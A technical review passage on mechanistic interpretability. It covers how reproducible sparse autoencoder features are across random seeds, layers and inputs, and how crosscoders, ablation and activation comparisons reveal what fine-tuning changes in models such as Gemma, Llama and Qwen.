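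Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but a chance match that close is extremely unlikely because random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with cosines that rarely exceed 0.1.

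The two SAEs trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. The two trained on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M had about 33,000 each and shared 42%. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the group behind the study, reported 53% for an SAE of the same size on the same layer, so the exact percentage is best treated with caution.

Some of the features without a partner made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in no other run. A single SAE therefore misses many interpretable features, so a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

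The share also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The type of SAE matters too, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Instead of comparing two SAEs, they trained 96 on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing:

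$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a matching feature}}{95}$$

They called a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75. Three types of SAE with roughly 60 active features per token compared as follows:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on active features | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
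| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, which keeps the 64 strongest features | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU type is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem for TopK, whose unstable share fell early and levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

In a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared, although the remaining ones could still get high interpretability scores. Testing for seed stability can therefore detect a failure that autointerpretability scores miss.

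### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features contribute much more than unstable ones to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. They removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate run, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being less active. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the predictions much more.

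Stable and unstable features also detect different things. Descriptions of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A researcher interested in grammar or meaning may therefore be less affected by seed dependence than the overall share suggests.

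An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Suppose a model represents some information in a plane within its activation space, and the activations are spread evenly over that plane. One SAE might use three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct every point in the plane equally well. The closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so the matching finds no shared features even though both SAEs span the same plane.

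Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 in general positions and confined the other 20 to a plane. The 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, while those in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing.

Evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. The main directions of one seed's unstable features described other seeds' unstable features almost as well as those seeds' own main directions did. However, these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features, so two of them would overlap considerably by chance. The results support a shared subspace as one cause of instability, but they do not show that every unstable feature comes from one.

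If an unstable feature is missing in a later comparison, it makes sense to check whether the new sparse autoencoder still reconstructs the same subspace. If it does, the information is probably still there in another form.

### Stability at different depths

In GPT-2, stable features became more common with depth. The pattern in the other models is less clear. The table shows the share of features that were stable, with the unstable share in brackets:

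| Model | Layer | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% (21.9%) | 38.7% (8.8%) |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% (8.0%) | 43.2% (5.1%) |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% (3.1%) | 43.3% (4.0%) |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% (13.6%) | 63.4% (4.9%) |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% (6.2%) | 31.6% (46.8%) |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1% (6.4%) | 45.6% (11.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7 | 65.3% (4.2%) | 58.8% (2.1%) |
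| Gemma-2 2B | 12 | 56.3% (1.3%) | 48.2% (2.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 18 | 68.1% (0.5%) | 50.9% (2.0%) |

With the larger dictionary, the share of stable features in GPT-2 is almost the same at layers 7 and 10. In Pythia, the share is highest at layer 7 with the smaller dictionary but lowest there with the larger one. Small differences are also unreliable. For GPT-2's layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues report a stable share of 44.7% in this comparison and 52.2% in their comparison of SAE types, apparently for the same type and size of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used feed-forward outputs in Pythia-160M and found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

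There is some reason to expect features to be less stable in early layers, but no depth reliably gives the most stable features. To compare two layers, a researcher has to measure seed stability at both, using the same type of SAE, dictionary size and number of active features.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training several large SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A high average means the feature is in a crowded region.

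They found that crowded features were more stable in Pythia-70M, though they had expected the opposite because similar directions could replace one another. If you pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Comparing how often the two features are active identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, while combining six statistics identifies it 87% of the time.

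A crowded feature might seem stable only because some direction in the second SAE is bound to be close to it. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The matched features' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of second-best matches had almost none, so the matched features did respond to the same tokens. Crowded features may be stable because models represent important concepts with many similar features, which every SAE learns.

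The prediction task was easier than it sounds because Lim and colleagues used three seeds and left out features that reappeared in only one of the other two runs, which are the hardest to classify. With three seeds, a feature that has a 50% chance of reappearing in each run will still look stable a quarter of the time. The method also needs recalibrating for other model families. On GPT-2 with Pythia's scaling, it did worse than chance (41%). Rescaling the statistics raised this to 77%. Crowding can help researchers decide which features to check first, but it doesn't replace running a second seed.

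### Why good scores do not guarantee the same features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its performance on tasks such as reconstructing activations or detecting concepts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these scores can be poor indicators of reproducibility. They trained SAEs on smaller samples of activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

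With 5 million tokens, a 16,000-feature SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B came close to the full SAE's reconstruction score, but only 2% of its features matched those of the full SAE under the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Autointerpretability did not rise steadily with more data, and in some settings it was higher with the smaller samples.

They also set out conditions under which two training runs would end up with the same features:

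1. Both runs have the same training objective.
2. The data are sufficient to represent that objective accurately.
3. Training actually reaches the best solution.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

More data helps with the second condition and perhaps the third, but not the fourth. In the plane example, both sets of directions are equally good, so no amount of data can make training more likely to find one than the other. The reconstruction score depends only on the sum of the active features, and many sets of features can produce the same sum.

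A researcher who only needs a good reconstruction can run the method with one random seed. But supporting a claim such as "the model has a feature for legal threats" requires a second seed, to check that the same feature appears again.

### Small changes to the input

A heat map should stay much the same when the picture changes too little to affect the prediction. A gradient map may not, because gradients can jump where the score changes gradually. Suppose two parts of an image supply evidence $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the class score is the larger value, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the map marks only the first part. At $(0.99, 1.00)$, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the map marks only the second. ReLU and max-pooling steps in an image classifier create many boundaries where the gradient jumps like this.

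To test for this, a researcher can add weak noise to the image several times, keep the copies whose class score barely changes, and compare their maps with the original image's map. They should do this at each candidate layer, since a map computed from the last grid passes through fewer of these boundaries than one computed from the pixels. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over noisy copies. This makes the map steadier, but the average may not describe the network's behaviour on the actual image. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) measures how much unstable gradients affect an explanation at a given layer by using the difference between the SmoothGrad result and the ordinary gradient.

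For language models, the equivalent question is whether a feature activates on new text with the same meaning. Researchers usually describe a feature by reading passages that activate it, so they don't see the passages it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages for each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. A watermelon feature that activates on eight of ten new passages about watermelons has a sensitivity of 0.8.

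One study tested an SAE with a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It measured each feature's sensitivity, which is the share of similar texts the feature responds to. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A feature that responds to 80% of similar texts will score 0.5 or less on ten passages about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have scored low by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the 23.

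The language model might also have written unsuitable passages. Human raters judged passages without knowing which ones had activated their feature. They found 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate it indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. So the failures were usually due to the features rather than the passages.

One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which matters when choosing between SAEs of different sizes at the same layer. The results cover only features common enough to yield 15 passages that also still responded to shortened versions of those passages. These requirements excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries.

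### From one layer to the next

The residual stream carries information forward, so we might expect a feature to persist from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training one SAE on the activations of all layers. Every layer uses the same dictionary, so there is no need to match features between layers.

Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but usually at only one layer for a given token. A feature might be active at layer 5 for one word and at layer 9 for another. Across eight models, a feature's spread over layers for one token was roughly 1% to 10% of its spread over all tokens.

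One possible reason is that the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature can drop out because new ones have become stronger. Shifts in a feature's direction with depth may also contribute, but the basic pattern remained when Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for them with the tuned lens. So when a feature is active at layer 14 but not at layer 15, the model has not necessarily discarded the information.

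When each layer has its own SAE, researchers have to match features between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this for the Gemma Scope SAEs of Gemma 2 2B by comparing the SAEs' weights, then asked a language model whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Almost none did before layer 10 of 26, but many did from layer 10 on. The similarity between a feature and its matches in later layers faded over about five layers.

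The SAEs themselves may be causing the lack of matches in early layers. In the first six layers, the number of active features per token varied between 59 and 141 from one SAE to another. When Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features reconstructed the next layer better.

The later matches may be close partly because of how the SAEs were initialised. Paulo and Belrose report that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so two neighbouring SAEs began with the same directions. This could make their features more alike than those of independently trained SAEs.

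Comparing two seeds at one layer first helps separate the effect of the seed from that of the layer. If two SAEs trained with different seeds at layer 20 share 60% of their features, and independently trained SAEs at layers 20 and 21 share 55%, the change of layer explains little of the mismatch. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer. A study of whether features persist across layers should therefore start with those that reappear across seeds.

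In image classifiers, researchers often use a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction for a concept such as "striped". As *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes it, the usual method trains a linear probe at the chosen layer to separate striped images from others. The CAV is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped examples. Researchers can then test whether the network's score for a class, such as zebra, rises when the activations move along the CAV:

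$$S = \nabla g_l(h_l(x)) \cdot v_l$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, $g_l$ is the rest of the network up to the class score, and $v_l$ is the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Scores for the same concept can contradict each other at neighbouring layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that, in one case, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The paper also measures whether concept activation vectors (CAVs) at two layers are consistent with how the network transforms activations between those layers. The CAVs were more consistent than random vectors, but not fully consistent, even when the researchers optimised them for consistency. The researchers suggest that the CAVs at different layers represent different components of the same concept.

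The mismatch may also vary with depth. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) found that it was highest at layers 5 and 6 of the network it studied and then fell. A TCAV result from one layer should therefore name the layer and include the scores from neighbouring layers. Before comparing layers, the researcher should recompute the CAV several times at one layer with different comparison images. If those CAVs differ substantially, a difference between layers may come only from the choice of images.

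### Stable and still wrong

An explanation that passes these tests is suitable as a baseline, but it can still be wrong. The Grad-CAM map in the worked example marks the same irrelevant cell every time because the method contains no randomness. Guided backpropagation gives much the same map for a trained network and a random one, which is a fault because the map should depend on what the network has learned.

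Researchers can also make a dictionary more stable without making it more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines include SAEs whose feature directions are random and fixed. If everyone used the same random directions, every run would reproduce every feature, although the directions would have nothing to do with the model. Ordinary SAEs may also have milder errors that repeat across runs. For example, if the penalty on active features keeps a mathematics feature inactive on algebra, it may do so with every seed.

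An unstable explanation can also contain some truth, as in the plane example. Researchers who intervene on a feature to test whether the model uses it should repeat the test with the matching feature from a dictionary trained with a second seed. An effect that appears with only one of the two features may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

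## What fine-tuning changes at different depths

Once an explanation is stable in the unchanged model, a researcher can ask what further training changes. Most language models in use have been fine-tuned after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given responses, such as good answers to requests (instruction tuning) or the output of a stronger model (distillation). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward, for example when its final answer to a maths problem is correct.

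Studies of where in the network fine-tuning acts seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers measure different things:

| Measure | Question | What remains possible if little has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | Does the same text produce similar activations in both models? | Other texts produce different ones |
| Importance under ablation | Does removing the same layer do similar damage in both models? | The layer now computes something else |
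| Set of features | Do the activations of both models contain the same features? | The model uses the features differently |

These measures can give different results. For example, fine-tuning could change what layer 20 adds for every instruction without changing how much the model depends on that layer.

### Activations on web text and on instructions

Early work on this question used BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer. Researchers usually fine-tuned one of these models for a single task and compared its activations before and after. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) review this and later work in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and report that the changes often occurred mainly in the upper layers, while the lower layers stayed largely the same.

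The residual stream may explain part of this pattern. If fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 5 in a 30-layer model, the activations of layers 5 to 30 can all differ, because each later layer receives the altered vector and passes it on. A large difference at layer 25 therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the weights of layer 25.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. For each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of every text in a collection and found each text's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two layers is the average share of neighbours on which they agree:

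$$M = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N_{\text{base}}(x) \cap N_{\text{tuned}}(x) \right|$$

Here $D$ is the collection of texts, $k$ is 10, and $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours of text $x$. If seven of a text's ten neighbours are the same in both layers, that text scores 0.7. With 2,048 texts, random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

On web text, the two versions of Gemma had similar activations at matching depths throughout the network. On IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the later layers were much less similar. A researcher who tested only web text would have concluded that instruction tuning had little effect at any depth.

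Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning may target processing that happens in the later layers, while the early layers process grammar and other things that both the base and instruction-tuned models need. They also mention that Gemma's developers may have trained only the later layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models and can't distinguish between these explanations.

The test texts can therefore change the result. A company that uses a tuned model to answer customers should compare it with the base model on customer messages, formatted as the model receives them, and use web text as a control. Even a score of 1 would not mean that the activations are identical. If fine-tuning rotated all of a layer's activations in the same way, every text would keep its neighbours, but a probe trained on the base model could fail.

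### Critical layers for mathematics

Measuring layer importance by ablation gives a different result. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: base, instruction-tuned, distilled, and trained with reinforcement learning. They removed one layer at a time by zero ablation and had the models write out answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

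| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 |
| Critical layers for mathematics | 23 | 15 and 18 |
| Relative depth | 0.82 | 0.47 and 0.56 |
| Part responsible, in the instruction-tuned version | Attention and feed-forward | Both at layer 15, almost only feed-forward at layer 18 |

Removing these layers lowered math accuracy by 60% to 80%. The same layers stayed critical in the fine-tuned versions, and the pattern held across all five difficulty levels of MATH500. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drop was 10% to 30%. Removing layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama left the models unable to write coherent text, which is consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that the first layer is sensitive.

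These drops are too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of an accuracy score on 500 problems is at most about 2.2 percentage points. It is less clear what the models lose. One published example asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen's solution still had the right steps, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama's steps were also sensible, but it calculated 20/8 as 4. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that these layers may matter more for arithmetic than for reasoning in general. Testing the models on logic puzzles without numbers would help separate the two.

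The contrast with factual recall may also come partly from the length of the solutions, as in Sun and colleagues' tests. If removing a layer spoils 30% of single steps, accuracy falls by 30% on one-step questions but by 76% on problems that need four correct steps ($1 - 0.7^4$). These figures happen to be close to the reported ones. The TriviaQA scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response. But if length were the whole explanation, layer 23 of Qwen and layers 15 and 18 of Llama should also have stood out on TriviaQA, only less strongly.

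To find out what happens at the critical layers, Nepal and colleagues sorted the tokens of a long prompt into clusters by their activations, once at the first layer and again at every later one. They compared the two sets of clusters with normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, D) = \frac{I(C, D)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(C) + H(D)\right)}$$

$H$ is the entropy of a clustering, and $I$ measures how well a token's cluster in $C$ predicts its cluster in $D$. The score is 1 if the clusters are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. On a prompt made of 14 maths problems with solutions, the score fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, but it stayed high on trivia questions. The curves looked much the same in the fine-tuned versions.

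Nepal and colleagues suggest that early layers group tokens of the same kind, such as numbers or operators, and that the critical layers mix them to compute how they relate. They call this analysis exploratory. It uses one prompt per task. The region in Qwen covers six of 28 layers, so a randomly chosen layer would fall inside it about a fifth of the time.

The evidence that the same layers remain critical after fine-tuning is fairly convincing for these two families, because three training methods led to the same layers. We would also expect this if fine-tuning makes modest changes to weights that already work. However, it doesn't show that the layers still compute the same thing. The study also used only zero ablation, so the damage could come from removing a constant vector that fine-tuning left unchanged. Repeating the test with mean ablation would rule this out.

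### Whether distillation spreads reasoning over more layers

Song and colleagues seem to contradict the claim that the pattern stays the same. They write that distillation "redistributes reasoning capacity more evenly across depth" and makes models more robust to losing a layer. Both teams used GSM8K to test Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so we can compare their results directly.

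Song and colleagues' measurements are much closer to those of Nepal and colleagues than their wording suggests. In both the base and the distilled model, the most sensitive layers were in the early and middle parts of the network, and removing them lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points or more. The distilled model was only slightly more robust to the loss of deeper layers. Distillation may have made the model rely on its layers a little more evenly, but it still depended heavily on particular ones.

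The distilled model also started from a higher accuracy, which makes the drops harder to compare. If a deletion took the base model from 65% to 5% and the distilled model from 85% to 25%, both would lose 60 points, but the base model would keep 8% of its accuracy and the distilled model 29%. A claim about how evenly the damage is spread across layers also needs a number to support it. One option is the exponential of the entropy of the layers' shares of the total accuracy loss, which works as a count of the layers responsible.

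Removing single attention heads from the distilled model lowered its accuracy only slightly. The largest losses were about 3 percentage points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. Even on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the smaller losses could be due to chance, especially since they are the largest among many heads.

Song and colleagues also exchanged weights between the two models, which is a more direct way to find where the effects of distillation lie. They replaced one layer's output projection, the matrix $W_o$, with the corresponding matrix from the other model:

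- Putting a base matrix into the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in early and middle layers and changed little in later ones.
- Putting a distilled matrix into the base model gave slight gains in the middle layers.
- Replacing the distilled model's matrices one after another lowered accuracy by up to 40 points after the first few layers. As they replaced more layers, accuracy approached that of the base model.

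The replacement tests suggest that the early and middle layers contain much of what distillation added. This is compatible with the usual finding that activations differ most in late layers, since a change to the weights of layer 10 can affect every activation after it. The cumulative test is weaker evidence than the single replacements. A model with a few base matrices and many distilled ones may do badly simply because its matrices no longer work together. In the reverse test, accuracy rose steadily as distilled matrices replaced those of the base model.

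A measurement that involves no deletion gives Song and colleagues some support. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* counts the directions needed to rebuild the activations inside each feed-forward part with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. If layer $l$ needs $d_l$ directions out of $D_l$, the unevenness of the whole network is the standard deviation over its layers:

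$$\sigma = \mathrm{std}_l \left( \frac{d_l}{D_l} \right)$$

General instruction tuning and further training on code or mathematics changed this unevenness by at most 10% in the models tested. The exception was the distilled Llama that Song and colleagues studied, whose unevenness of 0.075 was 26% below the base model's 0.101. During the pre-training of OLMo-2-7B, by comparison, unevenness fell by 53% from its peak.

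The distilled model may therefore use its layers slightly more evenly in this sense. But the number of directions in a layer doesn't measure its importance, and this is one model from a family whose profile was already fairly flat. The other results also don't establish that intrinsic dimension stays the same at every layer, because fine-tuning could reverse the profile and leave the standard deviation $\sigma$ unchanged. For example, three layers with shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the same $\sigma$ as three with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The measurements also used ordinary web text, on which Gemma's base and tuned versions had similar activations as well.

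### One dictionary for two models

Neither activation similarity nor ablation shows which features fine-tuning adds or removes. Training a separate SAE on each model isn't a good way to find out, because even two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half of their features. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models. It takes the activations of the base and the tuned model for the same text and encodes them as a single list of feature strengths $f_j$. It then rebuilds each model's activation with its own set of directions:

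$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}$$

Each feature therefore has one direction in each model, and the direction's length indicates how much that model uses the feature. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature seems to be new. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature.

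Minder and colleagues showed that this reading can be badly wrong when the crosscoder uses the common penalty on active features:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert \right)$$

The crosscoder's penalty shortens directions and can reduce a weak one to zero. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes $a$ to a model's activation. The crosscoder chooses the length $d$ that minimises $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 2 in the tuned model gives a length of 1.5. A contribution of 0.4 in the base model gives a length of zero, so the feature looks new even though the base model has it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

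A shared feature can also split in two. Suppose that both models represent false statements in the same way. The crosscoder can use one feature with two directions of length 1, for a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1)$, or separate features for the base and tuned models, for a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 0) + \lambda(0 + 1)$. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. After a split, the base model's feature seems to have disappeared and the tuned model's feature seems to be new. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

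The usual crosscoder, applied to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Researchers then estimated how much of each feature was still present in the base model's activations, both in the part the crosscoder had rebuilt and in the part it had missed. Most of the features turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

The remedy was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features by keeping only the strongest in each batch of text, 100 per token on average, without penalizing the length of the directions. Splitting a feature then uses up two of the limited places for active features instead of one. The crosscoder trained this way found fewer apparently new features, but most of them were real. They included features for false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and requests for harmful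 instructions.

Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the output and the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder rated as most specific to the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the more specific half of these features reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the usual crosscoder, adding the half that it rated as less specific reduced the divergence more.

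The effects of fine-tuning also depend on token position. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the response. Ordinary web text lacks these markers, so comparing the models on it would miss much of what chat training added.

Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from one that the base model already had but that was active on different texts. It also misses part of the difference between the models, since the reconstruction errors still contained a good deal of information about the chat model's behaviour.

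### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare the two types of training. They started from the same base models and trained them on the same 47,000 maths problems. For supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. For reinforcement learning, they received a reward based only on the final answer. Both methods improved mathematics, but their effects on other tasks differed:

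| Model | Training | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

To see what had changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues trained one crosscoder on each pair of base and tuned model and computed the tuned model's share of every feature:

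$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. Most features were close to this value after either type of training. But supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number of features with a share above 0.8, and a smaller group near zero that only the base model seemed to use. Reinforcement learning produced few features in either group. The same contrast appeared in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in a crosscoder trained on the base, supervised and reinforcement-trained models together.

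The contrast makes sense, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of another model's solution, while a reward for the final answer lets it keep its own style. However, the crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, which can exaggerate this kind of difference. In the earlier formula with $\lambda = 1$, suppose a feature contributes 1 to the tuned model. If it contributes 0.9 to the base model, the tuned model's true share is 0.53 and the crosscoder gives 0.56, which is close. If it contributes 0.5 to the base model, the true share is 0.67 but the crosscoder gives 1, so a moderate change looks like an entirely new feature.

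The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was also fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for the other method. Both settings are ordinary for their methods, so the result may well describe how people use them in practice. But supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might also leave most features unchanged. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles the solutions in the supervised training data. As with Gemma, this choice of text may bring out the differences that supervised fine-tuning causes.

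Shi and colleagues also followed the features during training. They saved five checkpoints of each run and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each one. With supervised fine-tuning, many features stayed on the list from early on. With reinforcement learning, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints had almost no features in common until late in the run. This could be because reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the features, or it could be a product of the method. The researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and separate dictionaries can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning also produced few features with extreme shares, so small errors could easily change which ones made the top 50.

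In a final experiment, they looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning helped on tasks other than mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. On all five tasks, 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B were more active in the trained model than in the base model. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Strengthening them in the base models made those models answer 12% to 56% of the questions correctly.

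These figures need a control. The base model gets all the selected questions wrong, so changing its answers can't lower its accuracy. If strengthening the features only made it pick another option at random, it would get a third of the four-option questions right, and most of the reported gains are about that size or smaller. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect depends on the particular features.

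All of these crosscoders were trained on the middle layer, so the study can't show whether supervised fine-tuning replaces more features in early or late layers. To find out, a researcher could train BatchTopK crosscoders at several depths, with two random seeds at each depth, on supervised and reinforcement-trained checkpoints with the same accuracy in mathematics.

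## Checking old probes and feature dictionaries after fine-tuning

A team that has built a probe or an SAE on one version of a model has to test it again on the next version. Fine-tuning often leaves the same layers critical, but it can still shift the directions that the old tool reads. In most published tests the old tool keeps working fairly well, though there are clear exceptions that the usual scores can hide.

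### An old SAE on a new model

In July 2024, researchers trained one SAE on layer 16 of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then tried each SAE on the other model. Their main score was loss recovered, the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

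Each $L$ is the average error in predicting the next token, with the activation set to zero, replaced by the reconstruction, or left alone. For the base model's SAE in the chat model, this gives

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

The chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01%. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites these two figures among the evidence that tools built on a base model often work on its chat version. Other measures from the same experiment are less favourable:

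| SAE trained on | Used on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 98.71% | 68.1% | 95 |
| Chat | Chat | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base | Chat | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Chat | Base | 96.82% | 52.6% | 72 |

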